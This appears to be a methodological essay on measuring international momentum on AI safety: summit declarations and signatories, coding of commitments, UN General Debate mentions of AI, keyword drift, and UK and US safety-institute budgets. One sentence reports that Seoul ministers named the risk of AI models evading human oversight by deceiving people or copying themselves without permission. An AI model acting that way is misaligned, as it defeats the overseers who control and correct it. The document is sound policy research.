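Defenders of the series can fairly reply that broad participation is an achievement in itself. Severe harm from AI would cross borders, and any worldwide rules would need the support of governments that were not invited to Bletchley. Fortune reports that many people hoped the New Delhi summit would help middle powers shape AI, so that a few American and Chinese companies would not keep most of the benefits. Even the British government, which hosted the Bletchley summit, stressed in a statement to Parliament that the signatories represented a majority of the world's population and economy.

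This is a good argument for holding broad summits. But broad attendance is evidence about safety only if the newcomers sign something about safety or act on it afterwards, such as by joining a testing programme. New Zealand's signature on the Bletchley Declaration is a small example. It came almost a year after the summit, when there was no ceremony to attend, and the text is mainly about the dangers of frontier AI. Costa Rica's late signature on the New Delhi text shows a similar willingness to join in, but it is not evidence about safety.

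The Bletchley Declaration could also be used to test the newcomers' interest in safety. The UK government's page, last updated in February 2025, doesn't list 60 of the 87 countries on the Belgrade copy of the New Delhi list as signatories. Twenty of them signing it would be much stronger evidence of momentum on safety than another 20 signatures on a text about access and skills. The fact that they haven't signed is weak evidence of indifference, since it isn't clear that anyone has asked them to.

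### Repeat attendance and rank

Following the same countries from summit to summit removes most of the effect of longer guest lists. All 28 Bletchley countries could in principle have signed every later text. Twenty-five signed the Seoul ministers' statement, 22 signed in Paris and 26 are on the Belgrade copy of the New Delhi list. The total number of signatories tripled over the same period, but the number from this group fell and then recovered.

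It also matters which countries sign. Brazil, China and Ireland did not sign the Seoul ministers' statement. The missing countries in Paris were Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States, and in New Delhi they were Nigeria and Türkiye. Only 18 of the 28 countries signed all four texts, or 19 counting New Zealand, which signed the Bletchley text late. None of the three states in the coverage measure signed all four.

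The rank of a delegation's head can indicate commitment that a signature doesn't, because senior politicians have little time and a government can sign a text without sending anyone. The official British lists name governments and organisations rather than individuals, and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan likewise lists states at the Seoul leaders' session, so the analyst has to collect the names of delegation heads from ministries and the press.

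The United States sent Vice President Kamala Harris and the commerce secretary to Bletchley, and China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, according to the law firm White & Case. In Paris, Vice President Vance led the American delegation, Reuters reported. China sent Zhang Guoqing, a vice premier and member of the Communist Party's Politburo, as President Xi's special representative. In New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, led the American delegation. China again sent a vice minister, Chen Jiachang. I-AIIG (2026), an institute at Tsinghua University, describes his speech.

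Both powers sent less senior people to New Delhi than to Paris, while the number of signatory countries rose by nearly half. However, China's rank was no lower than at Bletchley, and IAPS points out that the New Delhi summit coincided with the Chinese New Year. Britain, by contrast, sent its deputy prime minister, David Lammy, as the UK government's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth* (2026) reports. These three cases are weak evidence of falling interest in the summits. They are even weaker evidence of falling interest in safety, because Vance, despite his high rank, had come to Paris to talk about subjects other than safety.

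High-ranking officials can also attend more easily online. The Seoul leaders' session lasted 102 minutes, according to the Japanese ministry's timings, and required no travel. An analyst should record online attendance separately from in-person attendance in Paris or New Delhi.

Lists of leaders need checking name by name. *World Leaders at the India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (High Commission of India in Colombo, 2026) lists 20 leaders, of whom 15 are presidents or prime ministers. The others are three vice-presidents, the crown prince of Abu Dhabi and the hereditary prince of Liechtenstein. None of the 20 is from the United States, China or the United Kingdom. The list was published two days before the summit opened and shows only who was due to attend. IAPS's count of "more than 20 Heads of State" may therefore be too high, even with the host included.

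## Coding what declarations commit governments to do

To compare what governments promised at different summits, an analyst has to code the text of each declaration, not just record who signed it. Most of the work is deciding what counts as a promise, because summit texts consist largely of sentences in which governments recognise, welcome or affirm something without committing to do anything.

### From text to data

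The most developed rules for identifying commitments come from the University of Toronto, where the G7 Research Group has checked compliance with G7 promises since 1996. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) accepts a statement as a commitment only if it is discrete, precise, politically binding and about the future, and if it binds the members themselves. The verbs "commit", "will" and "intend to" count as commitments, while "welcome", "note" and "look forward" don't, and "promote" depends on the context.

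For the AI summits, three steps are enough:

1. Split the text into statements, one for each separate act.
2. Keep those in which the signatories promise to act themselves.
3. Record the subject, the actor, the deadline and whether an outsider could check the result.

The thresholds passage in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) is a good test for coding because it is one very long sentence. Ministers "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academics to identify the thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe. They also plan to define the capabilities that could pose such risks, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. These are two commitments, because governments could do one without the other. The subject of both is safety, the actors are 27 countries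 and the EU, and the deadline is 10 February 2025, though "ambition" softens it. An outsider could mostly check the result by looking for published proposals on that date, but would miss any that governments had circulated privately.

Coders should work from the agreed text, not descriptions of it. The UK government's press release on the Seoul meeting was headed "27 nations commit to work together on severe AI risks" and said the countries had signed up to developing proposals, which is firmer than the agreed text's "plan" and "ambition". After New Delhi, Partnership on AI said the declaration emphasised real-world usage data and multilingual models. Neither is in the text. Both resemble promises companies made the same week, and a coder relying on the summary would have credited them to governments.

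### Obligation, precision and delegation

Two commitments can both pass these tests and still differ a great deal in how firmly they bind anyone. The standard way to describe the difference comes from Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, which breaks international agreements down into three dimensions:

- Obligation: how far a rule or commitment legally binds the parties.
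- Precision: how unambiguously the rules define the conduct they require, authorise or forbid.
- Delegation: how much authority third parties have to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules.

How binding an agreement is, how precise it is and how much authority it delegates can vary independently. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on European security, was moderately precise, though its parties made clear that it was not legally binding.

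Abbott and colleagues also sort agreements into eight types by rating each dimension high or low. They put the G7 in the bottom type, low on all three, and the AI summits clearly belong there too, so high-or-low coding can't distinguish one AI summit from the next. The article's finer scales work better. The obligation scale has six levels, from an unconditional legal duty to an explicit denial of any intent to be bound. The precision scale has five, from rules that leave only narrow questions open to wording so loose that nobody could tell whether a party had complied.

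The table applies the method to one passage from each text. The passages come from copies published by the UK government (Bletchley), the Prime Minister of Canada (Paris) and the Embassy of India in Belgrade (New Delhi).

| | Bletchley Park | Seoul (ministers) | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | "Resolve to support" a network of research on frontier AI safety | "Plan to collaborate" on thresholds for severe risk | "Will keep addressing" AI's risks to information integrity | "Recognize the development of" the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools and benchmarks |
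| Commitment? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| About safety? | Yes | Yes | Borderline | Borderline |
| Deadline | None | Before the Paris summit | None | None |
| Can an outsider check it? | Partly | Mostly | No | Nothing to check |
| Obligation (6 = strongest) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Precision (5 = strongest) | 3 | 4 | 1 | Not applicable |
| Delegation | Lowest level | Lowest level | Lowest level | Lowest level |

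Obligation scores hardly vary. The first three passages are political promises from a meeting with no power to make law, and New Delhi scores lower only because its text calls the Commons "voluntary and non-binding". Delegation scores don't vary at all, since none of the passages gives an outside body any authority. Delegation would rise three levels on the article's eight-level scale for making and implementing rules if the summit series replaced what Velasco and colleagues call its ad hoc secretariat with a permanent one that published progress reports. Until then, precision is the only dimension that varies enough to be of much use in comparing summits.

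Adding the three scores together would be a mistake. As *The Concept of International Delegation* points out, high precision can go with low delegation, because a body with detailed instructions has less left to decide. A rise in one score could then cancel out a fall in another for reasons unrelated to momentum.

Ambition, meaning how far a commitment goes beyond what a party would have done anyway, needs its own code because a precise commitment can also be easy to meet. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally go 50 miles an hour. A sign saying "drive slowly" might slow them down more than a speed limit of 55 would.

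The Global Governance Program rates a commitment's ambition by its verb. Verbs that imply doing more than before, such as "build" and "implement", count as high ambition, while "continue" and "support" count as low. This method is fast and two coders would usually agree, but it gives some odd results. Because "promote" counts as high ambition, a promise to promote trustworthy AI would outrank a promise to continue testing every frontier model before its release. For four short texts, it is better to ask directly what a government would have to change.

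### How many safety commitments each text holds

The table below combines these rules with the earlier rule for marking a sentence as about safety, so it leaves out promises to address AI's risks in general. A statement is borderline if either its subject or its promise is in doubt.

| Text | Clear safety commitments | Including borderline ones | Clear ones with a date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 3 | 5 | 0 |
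| Seoul ministers' statement | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Paris statement | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| New Delhi Declaration | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Bletchley declaration contains three clear commitments: to intensify cooperation on frontier risks, to support the research network and to continue research on frontier safety. Two more items come from a list of what the governments' "agenda" will "focus on", but under the Toronto manual, agenda-setting generally gives direction without committing anyone. The declaration's only date is in its last sentence, where the governments "look forward to meeting again in 2024". That isn't a commitment under these rules.

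Whether Seoul promised more than Bletchley depends on how borderline commitments are counted. Four of Seoul's six are borderline: sharing test data, writing guidelines for safety testing, making safety work compatible across countries and supporting future reports on AI risk. All four probably concern severe harm, but their wording doesn't make this explicit. With counts this small, the comparison is a tie. It is more certain that Seoul's two clear commitments are the only ones in the series with dates.

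The fall after Seoul is much more robust. The two borderline items in Paris are promises to keep addressing risks to information integrity and to continue work on AI transparency, and only a generous reading would treat either as being about severe harm. The Paris signatories also reaffirmed a commitment to start a UN dialogue and a scientific panel on AI, but these cover AI governance as a whole. In New Delhi the governments promised to foster "shared understanding" of how AI can serve humanity and to advance their "shared aspirations", neither of which concerns safety.

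A summit's total also depends on which texts are coded. At Seoul, the leaders issued their own documents, separate from the ministers' statement. In the declaration reproduced by the Australian government, they "strive to promote cooperation on safety research". Including the leaders' documents would raise Seoul's total, but far fewer governments agreed to them than to the ministers' statement. An analyst should choose one text per summit or report each separately.

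The count also depends on the unit of coding. Mikulaschek and Perry (2012), in *Understanding Compliance with Security Council Demands*, record data separately for each addressee of a UN demand. Under that rule, Seoul's two clear commitments, each made by 28 parties, become 56, and Bletchley's three become 87. This suits their project, which was meant to study whether each government kept its word. As a measure of what a summit agreed, it would mix the number of promises with the number of signatories.

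A count of commitments also misses content that an expert would consider important. The Seoul ministers described in some detail how a model might help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or might itself evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. These descriptions aren't commitments, but they show that 27 governments were willing to name these dangers in public. The New Delhi text names no comparable danger. A second column listing the severe risks each text acknowledges would capture this difference, and it would also peak at Seoul.

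Coders also need to date declarations correctly. The draft that the Council of the European Union circulated on 10 February 2026 is almost identical to the text that governments endorsed in New Delhi, so the wording reflects the negotiations of the preceding weeks more than anything said at the summit. A coder should treat it as evidence about the end of the period between the Paris and New Delhi summits.

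### Why the G7 counts mislead

The G7 offers a much larger set of coded commitments, which shows how a count can rise while its relevance to safety falls. Scott reports 33 technology commitments at the 2024 summit in Apulia and 70 at the 2025 summit in Kananaskis. AI's share of them fell from over 85% to just over 67%. These figures imply that the number of AI commitments rose by roughly two thirds, from about 28 to about 47, so the lower share alone is not evidence that leaders were losing interest in AI. The share fell mainly because leaders made 21 commitments on quantum technology, a new subject for them.

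Kirton lists all 47 commitments from 2025, along with those from 2024, of which he counts 25 rather than 28. Two of the 25 commitments from 2024 contain some form of the word "adopt", compared with 20 of the 47 from 2025. About a dozen more from 2025 clearly concern adoption, such as a toolkit for organisations that deploy AI. Most of the 2025 list is about getting small businesses and public services to use AI.

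No item in either year clearly meets the definition of safety. Five items from 2024 are borderline, including closer coordination between the members' AI institutes and a promise to build on the Seoul summit. The only borderline item from 2025 is a promise to publicise the reporting scheme for a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI. This is thin evidence, but it suggests that safety commitments fell while the headline count rose. The 2024 headline count is slightly inflated because leaders repeated two promises in the same communiqué and Kirton's list includes each of them twice. One promise was to create a brand for companies that follow the code, and the other was for an action plan on AI at work.

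The totals for 2025 also differ. Kirton, Kulik and Warren (2025) counted 148 commitments just after the summit, 130 in the separate statements and 18 in the chair's summary. The later Toronto manual and *G7 compliance from Kananaskis to Évian amid shifting priorities* (Goheen and van Nieuwstadt, 2026) both give 150. The extra two may come from double counting. A table in the 2025 paper gives a total of 148, but its rows add up to 150 because gender and environment, with one commitment each, both appear twice. A recount could equally have produced the higher number.

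A difference of two in 150 is harmless, but the rules leave room for much larger ones. Under the manual, a series of measures serving one goal usually isn't several commitments, but the manual then counts a pledge to cut energy imports through conservation and alternative energy as two. The 2025 list counts one sentence about quantum technology, beginning "We acknowledge that", as five commitments. A coder who treated New Delhi's sentence on "the importance of security in AI systems" the same way could count four commitments where the table above has none, even though the manual's verb list rules out "recognize the importance".

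Differences like these can reverse a trend. The G7 Research Group (2026) writes that the digital share of G7 commitments grew at every summit after 2009 until Évian in June 2026. Scott counts 37 technology commitments in 2023, or 5.7% of that year's 653, so the share rises to 7.1% in 2024. Kirton counts 54, or 8.3%, so the share falls in 2024. Analysts should therefore never combine years from different publications, even those from the same research group.

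*The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance* (Kirton, 2026) counts 182 commitments at Évian, up from about 150. Even if leaders had again made 70 digital commitments, the digital share would have dropped from 47% to 38%. The G7 Research Group attributes most of the drop to the larger total and argues that the substance of the digital commitments made up for their lower number. It may be right about the substance, but confirming that requires reading the individual commitments.

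### Coding with language models

Two people can code the four summit declarations by hand in an afternoon. A language model becomes useful for larger sets, such as the 465 commitments from Apulia or every ministerial statement on AI since 2023. It can split the texts into statements and suggest a code for each. Researchers can also use it to test several coding rules quickly and see which conclusions hold under all of them.

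A model's total can match a human total even when the model has coded some sentences wrongly, so comparing totals isn't enough of a check. Suppose two people code 200 sentences and agree on 20 safety commitments. The model also finds 20, but only 14 are the same, so it has missed six real commitments and added six false ones. The analyst should report both kinds of error separately for each summit, because a model that tends to miss commitments in the Bletchley text and add false ones in the New Delhi text will hide a real decline, however accurate it is on average.

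Some further precautions cost little:

- Have the model quote the exact words behind each code, and let a simple program confirm that those words are in the text. This would have caught the error about multilingual models.
- Remove the summit's name and date first, since a model has probably read many articles calling Bletchley the safety summit.
- Have people code a fresh sample after the last change to the instructions, because the model will do best on examples that the analyst used to improve them.

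Researchers also use machine learning to predict whether governments will keep a promise. Rapson and Kirton (2024) suggest using G7 and G20 data for such predictions, to direct help to members at risk of falling short, and they discuss highly binding language as one feature that might improve compliance. These predictions depend on how commitments are coded, so mistakes about what counts as binding language would carry over into them.

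### Whether vague texts prepare precise ones

Diplomats might object that this approach unfairly marks down agreements in their early stages. Governments often begin with loose language because it is all they can agree on, and tighten it later. Abbott and colleagues give the example of the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which contained mostly general promises. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol added precise and elaborate rules. They also observe that even non-binding declarations can shape what states expect of one another and lead to firmer agreements.

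The objection is partly right, and one case from the summit series supports it. The promise made at Bletchley to support a research network was vague. Six months later, leaders took up the idea of cooperation on safety science in the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which led to the Network of government testing bodies. It would therefore have been wrong to code the Bletchley sentence as empty.

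By contrast, the summit texts became more precise about thresholds between Bletchley and Seoul, but the Paris text dropped the subject. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) still described defining thresholds as a "key next step" for the series. The ozone example is also less encouraging because the Vienna Convention was a binding treaty from the start, while none of the summit texts is binding. Agreements do not always get firmer with time, either. The rules on whaling stayed about as legalised as before, and those on exchange rates became less so.

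Vagueness alone is weak evidence that diplomacy is gaining or losing momentum. Tracking each promise into the next summit's text, and coding it as more precise, repeated, vaguer or absent, gives better evidence. Absence doesn't prove that governments gave up on a promise, since the UN dialogue promised in Paris took place in July 2026 even though the New Delhi Declaration didn't mention it. But if vague texts do lead to precise ones, some promises should become more precise within a summit or two. Anyone who believes that New Delhi's passage on security is a first step can write down now what the Geneva text would have to contain, such as a named body that will test models for severe risks by a given date.

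## Counting mentions in speeches and news

No summit will issue a declaration before June 2027, but politicians and journalists talk about AI all year. Counting how often they mention it measures attention in a way that doesn't depend on a summit host. The best regular source is the UN General Debate each September, where nearly every government speaks.

### The UN General Debate

In the UN General Debate, each member state gets one speaker, who can raise any subject. The suggested limit is 15 minutes, but nobody cuts off a speaker who overruns, according to Reilly (2026), in *UN General Debate spans global challenges, from climate change to nuclear risks*. Governments make no decisions in the debate, so they are fairly free to say what worries them, and they can mention a subject without committing to anything.

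Researchers can search these speeches in the UN General Debate Corpus. When Baturo, Dasandi and Mikhaylov (2017) introduced it in *Understanding State Preferences With Text As Data*, it held 7,314 statements from 1970 to 2014, averaging 123 sentences each. The corpus uses the UN's official English versions, so one list of English keywords covers every country. It now runs from 1946 to the present, and anyone can search it by word, country or year on its website, *UN Speeches*.

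The available counts of AI mentions come from three sources. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, recalled in 2023 that only two other leaders had used the term when he raised it in 2017. Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026) includes figures for 2022 and 2026 given by Khalilur Rahman, the General Assembly's president. The 2023 figure is from Digital Watch Observatory's *AI and Digital @ UNGA 78*, by the training organisation Diplo. Where a source doesn't give the number of speakers, the table uses an assumed total of 194, the number in both 2025 and 2026.

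| Year | Speeches mentioning AI | Share | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2, besides Guterres | 1% | Guterres |
| 2022 | 5 | 3% | Rahman |
| 2023 | 39 | 20% | Diplo |
| 2024 | No total | – | – |
| 2025 | No total | – | – |
| 2026 | 128 | 66% | Rahman |

None of the three explains what counts as a mention, so one total might include a passing reference to "emerging technologies" that another leaves out. But different rules could hardly explain the difference between five speeches and 128, and Rahman gave both numbers. He also said that more delegations discussed AI in 2026 than discussed climate change or human rights. Governments clearly pay far more attention to AI than they did before the summit series began.

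It is less clear how much of the rise is recent. The 2025 and 2026 debates are the fairest pair to compare, because each took place about seven months after a summit, but the 2025 total is missing. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, described AI as a key topic in 2024 but didn't count speeches. For 2025, Digital Watch Observatory's *The 80th session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 80)* (2025) reports that 297 of 1,281 "arguments", or 23%, concerned AI and digital issues. This can't replace a count of speeches, because one speech can contain several arguments and many digital issues don't involve AI. Anyone with access to the corpus could count the speeches for 2024 and 2025 in an afternoon, and should recount the other years by the same rule.

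UN officials can also prompt more states to mention a subject. Crisis Group's *Sobre la paz y seguridad en la Asamblea General de la ONU* (2025) found that the number of states raising UN reform grew from 100 in 2024 to 128 in 2025, when 73 of them named Guterres's reform programme. The UN held its Global Dialogue on AI two months before the 2026 debate, so some of the 128 speakers may have been commenting on UN business.

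### Separating danger from everything else

These totals don't measure how many governments talked about severe harm, and they count every speech that mentions AI equally, whatever position it takes. *AI at UNGA* (SDGCounting and Kickert, 2026) reports that in 2026 President Trump said his government would encourage faster development, while Brazil and Spain urged restraint. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that South Korea proposed a "Global AI Universal Basic Society". It also quotes Pakistan, which backed calls to pace frontier AI but warned that pacing must not become "a new form of gatekeeping".

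Searching for dangerous-sounding words is of limited help in finding warnings about AI, because the same words appear in passages that aren't warnings. In 2025 the United States announced an AI system to help enforce the ban on biological weapons. A search for "AI" near "biological weapons" would find that passage, although it presents AI as the remedy. In 2023, Israel's prime minister warned that self-taught machines could eventually control humans, while Malta's speaker complained of "deluded media headlines about the machines taking over". A search for machines taking control should find both speeches, but only the Israeli one expresses worry about it.

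Someone therefore has to read the passages. Applying the earlier rule for safety sentences to the 128 speeches of 2026 would take a day or two, and doing the same for 2025 would take about as long and give a usable comparison. Until then there is only scattered evidence. Guterres called AI an existential threat in 2024, and in 2026 he put "runaway AI" on a list of three. On 23 September 2026, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of advanced AI, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). This is decent evidence that the subject has become more prominent at the top of the UN, but much weaker evidence about the typical government, since France called the meeting while it held the Council's presidency.

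How much each speaker says about a topic also matters. Diplo found that 94 speakers, about half, touched on digital themes in 2023, but those themes filled only 2.51% of all the words, or roughly three sentences per speech. AP called AI "a sizzling topic" at that year's gathering. However, UN News' *AI reveals world's top 3 universal concerns* (2023), which reports the UN communications department's AI analysis of 178 of the speeches, lists AI as prominent for just one of five regional groups, Western European and other states. Reporters who cover AI probably notice it more than other listeners do.

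An analyst should report both the share of speeches that mention AI safety and the share of words about it. Raw word counts can mislead when compared over long periods. *Detecting Policy Preferences and Dynamics in the UN General Debate* (2017) shows that speeches got shorter as the UN gained members.

### Parliaments, news and searches

The General Debate happens once a year, too rarely to show when attention changed. Three other sources are available monthly or daily.

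| Source | What it samples | How to normalise it | What distorts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary records | Everything members say in one legislature | Remarks mentioning AI per 1,000 remarks | Recesses, elections, domestic bills |
| GDELT, a free database of online news | Articles from around the world, in many languages | Share of all articles monitored that day | Reprinted agency stories, changes in the outlets monitored |
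| Google Trends | A sample of Google searches | Share of all searches in that place and period, with the peak set to 100 | Homework, product launches, almost no data from China |

Counts from parliamentary records depend on small decisions about method, even though these records seem the most solid of the three sources. For *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the McKinsey Global Institute searched the debates of Canada's House of Commons for the exact phrases "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". A member who used a phrase five times in one remark counted once, but using it again after an interruption by another member counted as a second mention. A lively exchange could therefore score higher than a long speech. The search left out the abbreviation "AI", so the same search would now miss many remarks. Parliaments also mostly discuss domestic AI issues, so searching for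 the summits and the Network by name works better for measuring diplomacy.

Google Trends scales each download so that the highest point in the period is 100. Suppose a search term scored 80 in March 2024, and a later month then brings enough searches to reach 160 on the same scale. A new download will show the later month as 100 and March 2024 as 50, even though the searches made in March 2024 are the same. The analyst should therefore download the whole period at once instead of joining separate downloads.

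News volume nearly always peaks at summits. Governments invite reporters, ministers give interviews, companies hold announcements for the event, and editors who have paid to send reporters want stories. Most of that coverage would appear whether or not the governments agreed on anything, so a measure that includes summit weeks largely reflects the fact that a summit took place. It is better to leave out the two weeks on either side of each summit and take the median weekly share of coverage from the rest. The median also reduces the effect of spikes that follow incidents and model releases. Even then, the analyst should compare the same number of days after each summit, as with joint actions.

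News searches also pick up journalists' mistakes. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) explains AI as "artificial general intelligence", a term that usually means a system matching humans at most tasks. Anyone searching for that phrase to find articles about extreme risks would count this report, which covers a closing speech on peace, development and UN reform.

### When the words change

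Keyword counts track a topic only if people keep using the same words for it, and on AI safety they haven't. Britain's AI Safety Institute is now the AI Security Institute, and the Network has dropped "safety" from its name too. In September 2026, Trump and President Xi agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

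A hypothetical example shows how changes in vocabulary can distort a count of mentions. An analyst collects 200 government statements in each of two years. Careful readers find that 40 statements in each year are about AI safety, and that only the vocabulary differs between the years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety statements that say "AI safety" | 30 | 14 |
| Safety statements that say only "AI security" | 6 | 16 |
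| Safety statements that say only "super intelligence" | 0 | 6 |
| Safety statements with none of these terms | 4 | 4 |
| **All safety statements** | **40** | **40** |
| Other statements that say "AI security" | 5 | 15 |
| Result with the fixed keyword "AI safety" | 30 | 14 |
| Result with all three keywords | 41 | 51 |

Counting only the fixed keyword makes attention appear to fall by 53% when it had not fallen. Adding the new terms overcorrects, making attention appear to rise by 24%, because "AI security" also picks up statements about ordinary data protection.

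The remedy is to measure how often the list goes wrong each year and adjust for it:

true number ≈ hits × precision / recall

Precision is the share of hits that are about safety, and recall is the share of real safety statements that the list finds. Multiplying the number of hits by precision and dividing by recall gives the number of real safety statements. In Year 2 the wider list has 51 hits, a precision of 36/51 and a recall of 36/40, which gives the correct count of 40. Precision is easy to estimate by reading a sample of the hits. Recall takes longer to estimate because it requires reading a random sample of all statements, including those the list missed.

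Methods that group text by meaning can reduce the problem. *Mining United Nations General Assembly Debates* (2024) finds topics in the speeches this way, without a fixed keyword list. But these methods may treat "AI safety" and "AI security" as similar whether or not the speaker is talking about severe harm, so people still need to check a sample.

"Super intelligence" can also inflate a count. At the UN in 2023, Britain's deputy prime minister used "superintelligence" for AI meant to surpass human intelligence in every possible way. American officials now use the term even for chatbots, so an analyst who put it on a list of extreme-risk terms in 2023 would mistake those mentions for growing alarm.

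### Whether a new name is evidence

Some of these renamings may reflect a change in priorities. Governments choose names deliberately, and both the British institute and the Network dropped "safety" from theirs, which is fair evidence that the word had become less attractive politically. But the new names are a poor guide to the work, since the British institute's announced remit still included chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

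In the American case, by contrast, the new term "super intelligence" arrived together with the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue, a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents. A keyword list from 2023 could miss the dialogue, although it is probably one of the more important developments of the current interval between summits. Stan reports that Trump simply prefers the term, so the name is almost no evidence about priorities.

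The analyst should record a renaming once, as a dated event, with the old and new mandates side by side. If the new mandate drops a severe harm that the old one covered, priorities have changed. If only the name is different, the analyst should update the keywords and keep the same verdict on momentum.

### Falling attention without a decision

Suppose a careful count does show a fall. It is tempting to conclude that governments have decided to drop the subject, but attention often fades without anyone deciding anything. The American economist Anthony Downs gave the classic account in his 1972 essay *Up and Down with Ecology*, which describes an "issue-attention cycle" in five stages:

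1. The problem exists and worries specialists, but the public hasn't noticed.
2. Some dramatic event alarms the public, and people are confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. They realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged or bored, and another issue enters its second stage.
5. The problem settles into a long twilight with occasional revivals of interest. Institutions that governments created in the second stage often carry on working.

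The early summits fit this pattern quite well. Bletchley, held a year after the release of ChatGPT, looks like the second stage, and Paris, with its emphasis on investment, looks like the third. Competition between issues is visible too. Barbados's prime minister told the UN in 2023 that few people were focusing on AI because the climate crisis was "taking out all of the oxygen". Three years later, more delegations spoke about AI than about climate change.

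That last figure fits poorly with the view that attention to AI is already declining. Calling 2026 a revival would reconcile the figure with Downs's cycle, but a cycle that allows revivals at any time is hard to refute and useless for forecasting. Downs was also writing about the American public and about problems that stop being exciting, which AI may not do for a while.

Attention can also fall because countries come to see an issue as somebody else's problem. Crisis Group found that 138 countries mentioned the war in Ukraine in the 2022 debate and 106 in 2025. Nearly all of the drop came from countries outside the EU and NATO, where the number fell from 102 to 71, and many of them had come to see the war as a purely European issue. The same could happen to AI safety if most governments come to regard it as a matter for the United States and China. Analysts can't distinguish this from fatigue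 using the total alone, so they need a breakdown by country.

Downs's fifth stage is the most useful for judging momentum because it predicts that institutions can outlast the excitement that produced them. If mentions of AI safety fall while the testing bodies keep their staff and mandates, boredom is a better explanation than a decision to abandon the subject. If governments also close offices or withdraw money, they have made such a decision.

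## Tracking budgets, staff and secretariats

Budgets can show whether a government has chosen to fund AI safety over other things. A minister can praise AI safety in a speech without spending anything, but money spent on testing AI models can't also go to hospitals, so someone in the finance ministry has had to agree to it. Auditors also check the accounts. Budget figures still mislead, mainly because governments publicise new funding much more than they report how they spent it.

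### One sum in four stages

The British government's June 2025 Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years, included £240 million for the AI Security Institute (AISI). Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that this was part of £2 billion for the government's wider AI plan, so adding the two figures counts the £240 million twice.

| Stage | Where to look | Figure for AISI |
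|---|---|---|
| Announced | Spending Review, June 2025 | £240m |
| Appropriated | Main Estimate, May 2026 | £60m for 2026–27 |
| Spent | Accounts and later Estimates, from mid-2027 | Not yet known |
| Spent on safety work | A breakdown by activity | Not yet known |

The British financial year runs from April to March. Each spring a department asks Parliament for the year's money in a Main Estimate, and around February it revises the request in a Supplementary Estimate. The annual accounts then report what the department spent, called the outturn.

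AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), whose Main Estimate memorandum of 27 May 2026 lists £60 million for the institute in 2026–27 (DSIT, 2026). DSIT provides this figure as background and states that it is not a firm spending commitment. Parliament votes only on totals for the whole department, so ministers can change the institute's figure during the year without asking Parliament about AISI specifically.

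DSIT (2025) allocated the institute £66 million in April 2025, and the Supplementary Estimate memorandum (DSIT, 2026) raised this to £69 million by February 2026. The £60 million budget for 2026–27 is 13% lower than that final figure and 9% lower than the initial allocation. The 9% is the fairer comparison for now, because the 2026–27 budget may also change by February 2027.

A budget can also go unspent. DSIT as a whole spent £735.5 million less than its estimate in 2024–25, according to the National Audit Office (2025). That is more than ten times AISI's annual budget, though AISI itself may not have underspent. The February memorandum compares each body's budget with what it spent the year before. If DSIT keeps that format, the next one should show what AISI spent in 2025–26.

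The last stage is the hardest to check, since accounts seldom divide a small body's spending by subject. Without a breakdown, an analyst should treat the whole budget as an upper limit on safety spending. Even members of Parliament can struggle to question AISI. In September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a meeting request and had then offered a date when members would be away.

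American budgets go through similar stages under different names. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows a request to raise funding for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST, from $11 million to $28 million in the fiscal year that began in October 2026. In June a House committee advanced a bill to put the center into law and authorize funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorization permits spending, but Congress provides the money in a separate appropriations bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's text (2026) was still a draft on 12 November, six weeks into the year it was meant to fund.

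The wording of an appropriation also affects how much an agency must spend. Federal Budget IQ quotes the directions for fiscal year 2026, which set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research but "up to" $10 million for CAISI. Because the $10 million was a maximum, NIST could have given CAISI less without breaching the direction.

### What £240 million was worth

The £240 million is an example of how much smaller an announced sum can be once an analyst counts only the new money. In its October 2025 spending plans, DSIT (2025) divides the sum evenly over four years, from 2026–27 to 2029–30, or £60 million a year.

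The next step is inflation. Money that arrives in *n* years buys less than the same amount today:

real value = cash value / (1 + inflation rate)ⁿ

If inflation is 2% a year, the Bank of England's target, the £60 million for 2029–30 is worth £55.4 million in 2025–26 prices (60 / 1.02⁴). Adjusting each of the four years this way reduces the £240 million total to about £228 million, or £223 million if inflation is 3%.

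The analyst then subtracts the £276 million that the institute would have received over four years if it had stayed at its final 2025–26 budget of £69 million a year, in constant prices.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | – | £240m |
| Cash per year | 240 / 4 | £60m |
| Four years in 2025–26 prices | 58.8 + 57.7 + 56.5 + 55.4 | £228m |
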